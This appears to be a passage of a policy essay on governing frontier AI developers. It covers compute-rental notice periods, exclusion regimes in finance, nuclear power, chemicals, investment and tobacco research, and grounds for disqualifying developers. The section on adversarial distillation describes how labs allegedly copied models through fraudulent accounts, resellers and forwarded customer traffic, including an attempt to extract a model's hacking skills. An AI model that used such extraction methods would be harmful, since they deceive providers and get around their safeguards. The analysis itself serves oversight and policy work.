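- **Long contracts.** Reuters reported from an earlier draft of the prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A landlord would need to negotiate its own right to suspend service before signing. A tenant with such large bills would resist a vague clause that could cut off the compute it needs to earn the money to pay them.
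- **Dependence on the rent.** One customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon and Google have even more to lose, because they also own stakes in Anthropic and resell Claude (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026)).
- **A limited view of the tenant's work.** A landlord can measure how much electricity the chips use, but it may not be able to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. The tenant also has good reason to hide its work if the landlord builds competing models.

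SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily move Anthropic's capacity to other customers because compute was scarce. If so, the rent is a weaker reason to keep Anthropic as a customer than it looks, at least during a shortage. But the deal has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month. Few customers could take over that much capacity at once, and two empty months would cost SpaceX about $6.2 billion.

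A compute provider's limited view of how a developer uses its compute is a harder problem. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If SpaceX took back a data centre because of a dangerous training run, Anthropic could continue the run on Google's chips and offer its customers less instead.

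An outside evaluator could inspect the developer's work in confidence and tell the compute provider only whether the developer had met a specific condition, such as stopping a training run that failed a safety test. The provider would learn nothing useful about the developer's next model.

### How much notice is fair

An invented example shows why the notice period matters. A developer rents 30% of its total capacity from a competitor, which gives it 90 days' notice that the rental will end. The developer starts looking for a replacement that day, and all of the new capacity arrives 180 days later. It therefore operates with 70% of its original capacity for 90 days.

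The developer keeps its full capacity until day 90. It then runs at 70% until day 180, so it loses 30% of its capacity for 90 days. That equals 27 days of work at full capacity, or 15% of what it could have done in the 180 days. The general formula is:

*capacity lost = share rented × (replacement time − notice period)*

| Notice | Time at 70% capacity | Loss, in days of work at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
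| 30 days | 150 days | 45 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 27 |
| 120 days | 60 days | 18 |
| 180 days | None | 0 |

The effect on training could be much larger. If the developer normally uses 40% of its capacity to serve customers and protects all of that, the entire cut falls on the other 60%, and its capacity for training and research is halved for three months.

The replacement time is the least certain number in the example. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that SpaceX could supply Colossus 1 within a month of signing, because the data centre already existed and SpaceX could spare it. In a shortage, a tenant may not find another data centre with spare capacity. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. If the developer in the example needed a full year to replace the lost compute, it would lose about 82 days of work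 even with 90 days' notice.

The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The rent was still $1.25 billion a month at the time, so the cost could be higher now.

A fair clause would give the developer as much notice as it needs to replace the capacity, which is 180 days in the example. The landlord would keep collecting rent throughout, so its main drawback would be waiting to use the capacity itself. If the landlord could not wait, it could take back a third of the capacity on day 90, another third on day 120 and the rest on day 150. The developer would then lose 18 days of work instead of 27.

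A notice period of 180 days works when a compute provider wants its chips back or has found a developer that will pay more. It is too long if the developer is doing something dangerous, because the developer could finish a training run in that time. The clause could let the provider demand an immediate stop to the dangerous work once an outside evaluator had confirmed it, while the developer kept enough compute to serve its customers for the full 180 days. The evaluator would also have to check that the developer had not moved the work to another provider's chips.

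## Exclusion rules in finance, nuclear power, chemicals, investment and tobacco research

Most exclusion rules among AI developers are less than two years old, and few have been tested in a difficult case. Finance, nuclear power, chemicals, investment and tobacco research have decades of experience with such rules. Their rules have been through lawsuits, accidents and political disputes, and economists have measured how one of them affected pollution.

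### Finance: a closed list and compulsory membership

FINRA is the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, which means an organisation of firms that sets rules for its own members and can discipline them. Congress wrote its main grounds for exclusion. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lists the events that cause a "statutory disqualification", and FINRA applies the same list through its by-laws. The main events are:

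- a conviction in the past ten years for any felony, or for certain lesser crimes such as theft or forgery;
- a court order that forbids the person or firm to do securities business;
- a finding by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, of a wilful violation of securities law;
- a wilfully false statement in an application to a self-regulatory body;
- expulsion or suspension by another such body.

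The last item also covers foreign exchanges and foreign equivalents of American self-regulatory bodies, according to the statute quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA's By-Laws, Article III*. A trader expelled by a foreign exchange therefore can't simply start again in the United States.

FINRA can't add a ground for exclusion to the list just because it dislikes an applicant. It rarely has to prove that the disqualifying event happened, since a court or regulator has usually made that finding already. The accused could contest the evidence in that proceeding, before anyone in the industry had a say.

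A closed list can still produce harsh results. In 2018 the SEC invited investment advisers to report themselves if they had put clients into needlessly expensive fund shares without disclosing their own financial interest. FINRA warned that the SEC might find that a participating firm had wilfully broken the law, which would disqualify it. A firm deciding whether to report itself therefore had to weigh lighter treatment from the SEC against the risk of disqualification.

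A firm can also become disqualified if it is associated with someone it knows, or should know, to be disqualified. According to FINRA, "associated persons" include companies as well as people. Because the term covers owners that control a firm, a brokerage with a clean record could become disqualified if a disqualified company buys it.

Disqualification does not have to be permanent. The route back has several steps:

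1. A firm that wants to employ a disqualified person files an application, and usually proposes a plan for supervising that person closely. Without an approved application or some other exemption, the person can't work for any member firm, as BCLP's *SEC Issues Two Recent Statutory Disqualification Decisions Involving Practical Issues And Considerations* (2020) explains. A disqualified firm applies for itself.
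2. FINRA's staff can approve some applications. If they don't, the applicant can have a hearing. A specialist committee considers the case, and FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council decides it, under the procedure in the Federal Register (2009).
3. The SEC can block an approval or hear an appeal against a refusal. An applicant that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.

FINRA has to judge whether the applicant's return would create an unreasonable risk of harm to investors or the market. So the system still involves discretion despite the closed list, but FINRA exercises it at the end, when the applicant is already excluded and has to make the case for returning.

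Expulsion from FINRA is severe because membership is compulsory for most brokerage firms, so an expelled firm can't keep serving the same customers as an independent broker. By contrast, a developer expelled from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could keep selling its models.

The severity also worries judges, since a private body can close a business. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure when, in November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred it from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision. The judges reasoned that Alpine would probably go out of business while waiting for the review, so a later victory would be worth little. FINRA could still investigate Alpine and impose lesser penalties in the meantime.

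### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors' staff

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Because one company had run the plant badly, the whole industry faced angry neighbours and new regulation. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this predicament and describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

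INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. The team watches the staff at work, checks maintenance and studies how managers deal with problems. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The institute keeps these ratings from the public. It sends its findings to the company's senior managers, and at a private annual meeting it tells the chief executives of all the member companies how their plants compare. An executive with a failing plant sits among colleagues who could lose billions of dollars if that plant had an accident.

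Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it makes it harder to share the same information with a public regulator. INPO gave some of its reports on safety incidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants, on condition that the NRC kept them private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold information a company had given it voluntarily if the company would not normally release it to the public. The ruling let INPO keep sharing reports with the NRC without making them public. The two bodies still cooperate closely, and they jointly report on American nuclear safety under an international treaty in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

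The NRC requires a plant's owner to carry property insurance, normally at least $1.06 billion for each site. The main supplier is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own. It insures INPO members and considers their INPO ratings when it sets premiums. No statute requires a utility to join INPO, but one that left would struggle to find the insurance it needs to keep its licence.

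#### Peach Bottom

The system's limits became clear at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge the company with a safety violation.

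On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had slept and played video games on duty. INPO had correctly diagnosed the problem in its warning more than two years earlier, but the people living near the plant didn't know about the diagnosis.

INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. In January 1988 it sent Philadelphia Electric a severe criticism of the company's top managers, whom it blamed for the problems in the control room. The company's chairman and president both left within months. The plant restarted in 1989.

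In INPO's favor, engineers from other utilities found the decline early, and pressure from the industry helped to remove executives, which the NRC would have found much harder to do. But Philadelphia Electric ignored its peers until the NRC closed the plant, which suggests that INPO's criticism was far more effective once the NRC had shown it would act. INPO did not need to expel Philadelphia Electric, and expulsion would have been an odd remedy because the company would have kept its reactors but lost the inspections and advice it most needed.

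INPO also had the advantage that most American utilities in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own region, so a visiting engineer from another state couldn't use what he learned to take customers. But an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see a competitor's plans.

### Chemicals: a code with little behind it

In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical association soon created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and the American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. By 2000 the programme had spread to 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

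Members of the American association had to commit to principles and codes covering matters such as pollution prevention, transport and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not require outside checks of the reports for the first decade. The association could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but it did not use this power.

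An expelled member would have lost little in any case. Nash notes that a company can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. If the association persuades Congress to drop a costly rule, non-members no longer have to follow it either.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems for programmes of this kind:

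- **Adverse selection:** the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they are the keenest to join.
- **Moral hazard:** a company can relax once it has the label, if nobody checks what it does.
- **Free riding:** a company can stay outside, spend nothing and still benefit when the industry's reputation improves.

#### What the studies measured

King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the annual reports in which American law requires plants above a certain size to tell the government how much of each listed toxic chemical they have released. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is.

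A large plant usually releases more pollution than a small one, and a dye works more than a soap maker. King and Lenox therefore estimated the pollution expected from a plant given its size and line of business, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. This let them compare the performance of similar companies.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than their peers, as adverse selection would predict. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the whole industry was getting cleaner at the time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A member could therefore truthfully advertise that its pollution had fallen since it joined, even though it was falling behind non-members.

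Companies choose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that membership slowed a company's progress. Members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. Companies also report their own pollution figures, so a member that took the programme seriously might have counted its releases more carefully and so looked worse.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed the first of these problems more thoroughly in a 2013 study. They compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

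The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. In a companion study, also from 2013, participation in Responsible Care cut accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69%, a large effect for a programme without outside checks. One likely reason is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it by killing its workers, damaging its equipment and bringing bad publicity. Slightly higher emissions cost the company almost nothing and are hard for neighbours to notice. A voluntary code may help companies do what already serves their interests, but do much less to prevent harm to others.

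Responsible Care never credibly threatened to expel members, so these studies can't show by themselves whether such a threat would have helped. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the environmental programmes of four trade associations. Some of the associations, including the forest-products industry's, had expelled members for failing to comply. They found that polluters were drawn to Responsible Care, but did not find the same pattern where an association credibly threatened expulsion. A company that doesn't intend to comply has less reason to join a group that may publicly expel it.

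Four programmes are too few to settle the question, especially as chemicals and timber differ in many other ways. The threat may also work mostly by discouraging dirty companies from joining, which would make the members cleaner on average even if no factory changed anything.

The American association did strengthen Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. It later required outside certification of the management system. Citing a federal report, King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He also argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, on impartial checks and on a forum for changing the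 rules.

### Investment: Norway's test of unacceptable risk

Norway invests its oil and gas revenue abroad through the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. Since 2004 the fund has followed ethical guidelines that bar it from investing in certain companies. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund and makes the final decision on exclusions. Until November 2025 an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to exclude.

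One of the two kinds of grounds for exclusion in the guidelines is a company's products, such as tobacco, recreational cannabis, certain weapons and, above set limits, coal. The tobacco rule leaves almost no discretion, because a company that makes cigarettes is excluded. The weapons rules have been harder to apply. A nuclear weapon contains hundreds of specially made components, and in 2017 the council hired an expert to help it decide which were important enough to count. The council did not originally treat submarines that carry nuclear missiles as sufficient grounds for exclusion, but the government changed the guidelines in 2021 to include them.

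The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2021) also allow the fund to exclude a company for its conduct. The fund may do so if there is "an unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to or is responsible for serious wrongs such as systematic human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. The list ends with "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms", so it is open-ended, unlike FINRA's.

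The council assesses future risk. A company that used forced labour five years ago but has reliably stopped may pose no unacceptable risk, while one that has published a good policy but kept the same recruiters probably does. The council asks how serious the wrongdoing is, how closely the company is involved and how likely the practice is to continue. It also considers whether the company supplies something specially adapted to the wrongdoing or a product anyone could buy. Since 2021 it has given more weight to whether a company will share information, particularly where outsiders can't easily get it themselves.

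#### How the council used its power

The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the council assessed more than 1,000 cases over those eleven years and was in contact with about 60 companies a year. It sometimes sent consultants to factories and plantations, usually looking at several companies in the same industry or country to compare them. A company facing exclusion for conduct could present its views early and comment on the draft recommendation.

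Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice in that period. In seven cases where the council recommended exclusion, the bank instead put the company under observation, normally for four years, and kept its shares. Both bodies published their decisions and reasons, which gave other investors the results of months or years of investigation.

The Council on Ethics reviewed every excluded company each year, and 20 companies were readmitted during the period. The guidelines required the council to publish its routine for these reviews and to tell excluded companies about it. A company therefore knew whom to persuade and roughly what to show, and it didn't have to wait for a fixed term to end.

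#### The suspension and the review

In the summer of 2025, on the council's advice, the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery. The council had found an unacceptable risk that the company was contributing to serious violations, because Israeli authorities used its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department objected publicly. That November the Norwegian parliament voted to suspend exclusions based on the council's advice while a committee reviewed the rules.

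Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that the world had changed since 2004. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, made up 16% of the fund's shareholdings, and he warned that the guidelines might force the fund to sell its shares in the world's largest companies, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*. The fund would then no longer be a broad index fund. A member of the Socialist Left party said the government was simply afraid of how President Trump would react. The government denied that it was acting to avoid upsetting the United States.

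The interim rules kept the same list of grounds. The council continued to investigate companies and intended to apply the same threshold. But it now had to send its assessments to the bank privately, without recommending exclusion, and the bank decided what to do as an ordinary shareholder. By October 2026 the fund had not sold its shares in any company on ethical grounds since the suspension, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. This is not surprising, because Parliament had asked for a pause. Still, exclusions stopped completely even though the written grounds barely changed, which suggests that exclusions had depended on the council's public recommendation.

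The review committee reported on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises its main proposals. When the council finds a serious risk, the bank would normally try to change the company's behaviour first and exclude it only if that fails. The council would stay independent but would no longer recommend what action to take. The bank would still publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons for excluding them.

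Trying persuasion first has some merit, because a shareholder can vote at meetings and question directors, and it loses both powers when it sells. But persuasion can go on indefinitely if nobody sets a deadline, and the bank would be judging whether its own efforts had worked.

The committee also proposed letting the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. The exception would cover companies based in a nuclear-weapon state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is an ally of Norway, which means the United States, Britain and France. The exclusion list includes Boeing, BAE Systems and the Indian company L&T. Boeing and L&T are excluded for the same kind of product, but only Boeing could return, because India has not joined the treaty. Exclusion would therefore depend partly on where a company is based.

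Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who chairs the council, called the proposals unacceptable and said he would resign if the government adopted them. In ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego* (2026), he argues that the old division of work made decisions predictable and kept politics out of them. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi*, and the government plans to put its own proposals to parliament in the spring.

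### Tobacco research: refusing an industry's money

For decades American tobacco companies paid for research that helped them cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In 2006 a federal judge found that the leading companies had deceived the public about those dangers for about fifty years.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the articles by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Article quality, topic and year of publication did not explain the difference. The study can't show whether industry money changed researchers' minds or went to researchers who already agreed with the industry, but either would be a reason to distrust the articles.

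Some funders and journals therefore refuse to deal with anyone who takes tobacco-industry money. Wellcome, a large British medical charity, will not support researchers who hold or are applying for a tobacco-industry grant. Cancer Research UK can also refuse to fund a scientist who has taken nothing from the industry but works so close to a tobacco-funded group that they might share equipment. This gives scientists a reason to object when a nearby colleague considers an offer from a cigarette company.

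In 2013 the editors of the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, and three of its sister journals announced that they would no longer consider research with tobacco funding. Ten years earlier the *BMJ*, relying on disclosure and peer review, had published a partly tobacco-funded study that found no significant link between passive smoking and deaths from heart disease or lung cancer. Reviewers see only the submitted paper, not the studies a sponsor stopped or never published. This weakens the usual objection to a ban, which is that editors should judge the work and not its sponsor.

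Each funder or journal sets its own rule on tobacco money. To apply it, the funder or journal only has to establish who paid for the research, not prove that a particular study is dishonest. Researchers can avoid exclusion by declining the money, so the rule influences their behaviour.

#### Vectura

Vectura was a British company that developed inhalers and inhaled medicines for conditions such as asthma. Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, bought it in 2021 for about £1 billion as part of a plan to earn more from products other than cigarettes. Health charities and lung doctors protested that a company whose products cause lung disease would profit from treating it, and some respiratory medicine organisations stopped working with Vectura.

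Vectura's scientists were working on the same inhalers as before Philip Morris bought the company. Like Cursor's users when SpaceX bought Cursor, the people hurt by the exclusion had not chosen the new owner. But OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX might do with its models, while the medical organisations mainly wanted to deny Philip Morris the respectability of belonging to their field. A promise by Vectura to behave well would not have met that concern, because Philip Morris would still have gained respectability from owning it.

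Philip Morris agreed in September 2024 to sell Vectura to Molex, an American electronics company, for £150 million and up to £148 million in later payments, which together come to less than a third of what it had paid for the business. Philip Morris blamed opposition to its plans, which it considered unwarranted. It also had other reasons to value the business less, because a trial of an inhaled aspirin had produced disappointing results and it had written down its health division by $680 million in 2023. Exclusion probably contributed to the loss, but the size of its effect is unknown.

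The sale also removed the ground for excluding Vectura. When a rule excludes a company because of who owns it, a sale clearly removes that ground for exclusion, but only the owner can decide to sell.

### The five systems side by side

| System | Benefit withheld | Ground | Who decides | Penalty | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The right to work as a broker with the public | A closed list of events in federal law | FINRA, with review by the SEC and courts | Disqualification or expulsion | An application, often with a supervision plan |
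| INPO | Good standing among utilities and cheaper insurance | Poor results in an inspection | INPO's inspectors and leaders | A low rating, pressure from other utilities and higher premiums | A better result at a later inspection |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Membership of the trade association | Ignoring the codes | The association | Expulsion in theory | Never tested |
| Norwegian fund before November 2025 | Investment by the fund | Certain products, or an unacceptable risk of serious wrongdoing | Norges Bank, usually on the council's advice | Sale of the shares, or observation | Yearly review by the council |
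| Tobacco bans | Grants, publication and scientific contacts | Tobacco money or ownership | Each funder, journal or society | Refusal | Giving up the money, or a new owner |

FINRA and INPO can change how a company behaves because they withhold something it can hardly do without. Much of this pressure comes from the law, which applies directly to brokers and reaches nuclear plants through compulsory insurance. Responsible Care had less leverage because it withheld membership of an association whose main achievements also benefited non-members.

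A company excluded by the Norwegian fund or a medical journal can usually find another investor or another journal. These rules mainly serve the fund and the journal themselves, by keeping the fund from profiting from serious wrongs and the journal from giving credibility to a cigarette company. A developer could defend refusing to sell its model to an unsafe competitor on the same grounds, but it shouldn't then claim that the refusal makes the competitor safer.

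Each system also needs a source of facts. FINRA uses verdicts that courts and regulators have already reached. This is cheap and fair, but it works only in a field with plenty of law, and courts have so far rarely ruled on whether an AI developer has been reckless. INPO had to build its own inspections, and the Norwegian council pays investigators. The tobacco bans require only that researchers declare who paid for their work, and a dishonest researcher can lie about that. Responsible Care at first relied on companies' reports about themselves, which didn't show the public or the other members which companies were keeping their commitments.

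Outside reviewers help in different ways. The SEC protects brokers from FINRA, while the NRC gave INPO's warnings a force they had lacked. Norway's council made it harder for the bank to overlook a company, until parliament suspended the council's right to recommend exclusion. A single vote was enough because that right came from guidelines that politicians could change.

Before that vote, the fund had excluded dozens of smaller companies without a comparable crisis. A decision about a large American manufacturer led to the vote, and the minister expressed fear that companies like Microsoft and Nvidia could be next. FINRA can expel one brokerage among thousands, and investors will find another. A group of frontier developers might have only six or seven members, each about as hard to expel as Microsoft would be for the fund to sell.

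## Defining the conduct that disqualifies an AI developer

A group that wants to exclude developers for what they do must first name the conduct. FINRA takes its grounds from federal law, but no statute lists the offences of an AI developer. The group would have to write its own list, and the authors would compete with the companies they might exclude. Four questions help to judge a proposed ground:

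1. Can outsiders observe the conduct?
2. Can they trace it to the company, and not to a reseller, a customer or a thief?
3. Does the ground separate fault from bad luck?
4. Would the companies that wrote it accept it against themselves?

Developers can easily answer the fourth question dishonestly. As a check, each developer drafting the definition can apply it to its own record over the past two years before anyone votes. If the draft would have excluded one of them, and that developer doesn't think it deserved exclusion, the draft is too broad.

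Six kinds of conduct come up in disputes about AI developers as possible grounds for disqualification: adversarial distillation, breach of contract, breaking one's own safety policy, having a serious incident, hiding a serious incident, and supplying or refusing to supply military users.

### Adversarial distillation

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026, and added Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

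In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and accused seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as the first four plus Z.AI, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Fraudulent accounts reported in September |
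|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Not stated |
| Z.AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |

These figures cover different lengths of time, so they don't show how fast the copying grew. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

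Anthropic says that data attached to the requests in the February campaigns led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. To trace MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic compared its timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

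If this account is accurate, it is strong evidence. But Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its word. Resellers also make tracing harder. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer can also buy saved Claude conversations from a reseller and train on them without sending Claude a request.

The US security agencies' list of suspects differs from Anthropic's in including StepFun and omitting Xiaomi and SenseTime. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. If a group excluded any developer facing a credible accusation, its decisions on StepFun, Xiaomi and SenseTime would depend on which accuser it believed.

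*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry thus offered two different defences, denying the conduct and calling it normal. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*.

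In June 2026 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that Chinese companies were climbing. Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime as well, which Global Times also reported.

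#### The argument over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat several leading American models at programming. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

Outsiders could partly test this claim because anyone could question the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but people have posted many conversations with Claude online, and a model trained on those pages might pick up the name without distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers found the evidence for distillation lacking, and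 that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Anthropic's September report supports the general accusation against Moonshot better than it supports Kratsios's version. It says Moonshot sent most of its requests to Opus, a different Claude model, and mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable. That case seems to have been Z.AI's, since Infobae says Z.AI tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the model's defences were too strong.

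#### Musk's admission

The clearest admission came from an American developer, xAI. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked Musk, who was under oath, whether xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's. Musk replied that "generally all the AI companies" did this. When the lawyer took that as a yes, Musk answered, "Partly." The wording comes from WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, which is a best-effort record of the exchange and not an official transcript.

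When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, it wrote that Musk had admitted xAI "had violated OpenAI's terms of service". According to WIRED, Musk admitted that xAI had done some distillation, but did not say how much or whether it had broken any terms. OpenAI's inference is plausible because its terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, but a group that wants to use the admission as proof should read the official transcript first.

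Musk's sworn admission of distillation by xAI is better evidence than most accusers get. Yet OpenAI later agreed to keep supplying SpaceX, which owns xAI, under stronger protections, while the US Treasury threatened Chinese distillers with sanctions. There are reasons to treat them differently, since Musk admitted nothing about fraudulent accounts and xAI is not in China. But neither reason would matter under a rule that names only distillation as grounds for exclusion.

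Developers writing such a rule also have to consider what they trained their own models on. Music Business Worldwide notes that several music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and that one of the suits covers more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic argues that this was fair use, which US copyright law permits. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic could not comfortably accept "training on others' work without permission" as a ground for exclusion, though it could accept a ground that depended on deceiving a provider.

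### Ordinary use, licensed distillation and copying

Fortune (2026) described the dispute over Anthropic's first accusations as partly about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Providers find that line hard to identify. For example, three hypothetical customers might each send 100,000 programming problems to the same model in a month and ask it to explain its steps.

- A software company uses the answers to check its own product every night.
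- A bank has the provider's permission to train a small internal model on the answers.
- A rival developer secretly trains a competing model on them.

The provider receives almost the same text from all three customers, and all three show the signs of distillation that Anthropic looks for. They differ in whether they have a licence and in what they later do with the answers, on computers the provider can't inspect.

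Even a good detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 300,000 business customers, of which 30 are secretly distilling its model. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand. It would flag 27 distillers and about 300 honest customers, so only about 8% of those flagged would be guilty. The provider can investigate each one before closing an account, but a group that treated a flag as proof would mostly exclude innocent companies.

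The newer campaigns are harder still to recognise. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's. It says DeepSeek did something similar. The requests from Moonshot's customers were ordinary use, written by people who wanted help with their work. They became distillation only when Moonshot saved some of the answers and trained on them.

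A minimum number of exchanges would be simple to apply, but it would miss small campaigns that work. Under a minimum of one million, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would not have counted. Anthropic says its own research achieved large gains with fewer exchanges than the later campaigns collected.

Deception is a better ground for exclusion than traffic. A group could exclude a developer that obtains access to a model with a false identity or stolen credentials and then trains its own model on the answers. Investigators can prove that a credit card was stolen more easily than they can prove what happened in a rival's training run, and a developer that opens thousands of false accounts does so deliberately. This rule would also not penalize academic work. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, which covers the Frontier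 Model Forum's exchange of warning signs, cites Stanford University's Alpaca model as an early example of distillation, and Stanford's researchers published how they had made it.

Under this wording, however, Musk's admission would not be enough to exclude xAI. A group that also wants to exclude developers for openly breaching a provider's terms needs to add that as a second ground.

### Breach of contract

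Breach of contract, which OpenAI relied on when it gave notice to SpaceX, seems too broad a ground for disqualifying a developer. Many breaches involve no serious fault. A customer may pay late, misread an ambiguous clause, or decide that paying damages is cheaper than fulfilling the contract. None of this makes it dangerous to share safety findings with that customer.

Outsiders rarely see the contract and often hear of a breach only from the company alleging it. Anthropic alleged a breach when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025. If an allegation were enough to disqualify a developer, OpenAI could lose its own membership on the same ground it used against SpaceX.

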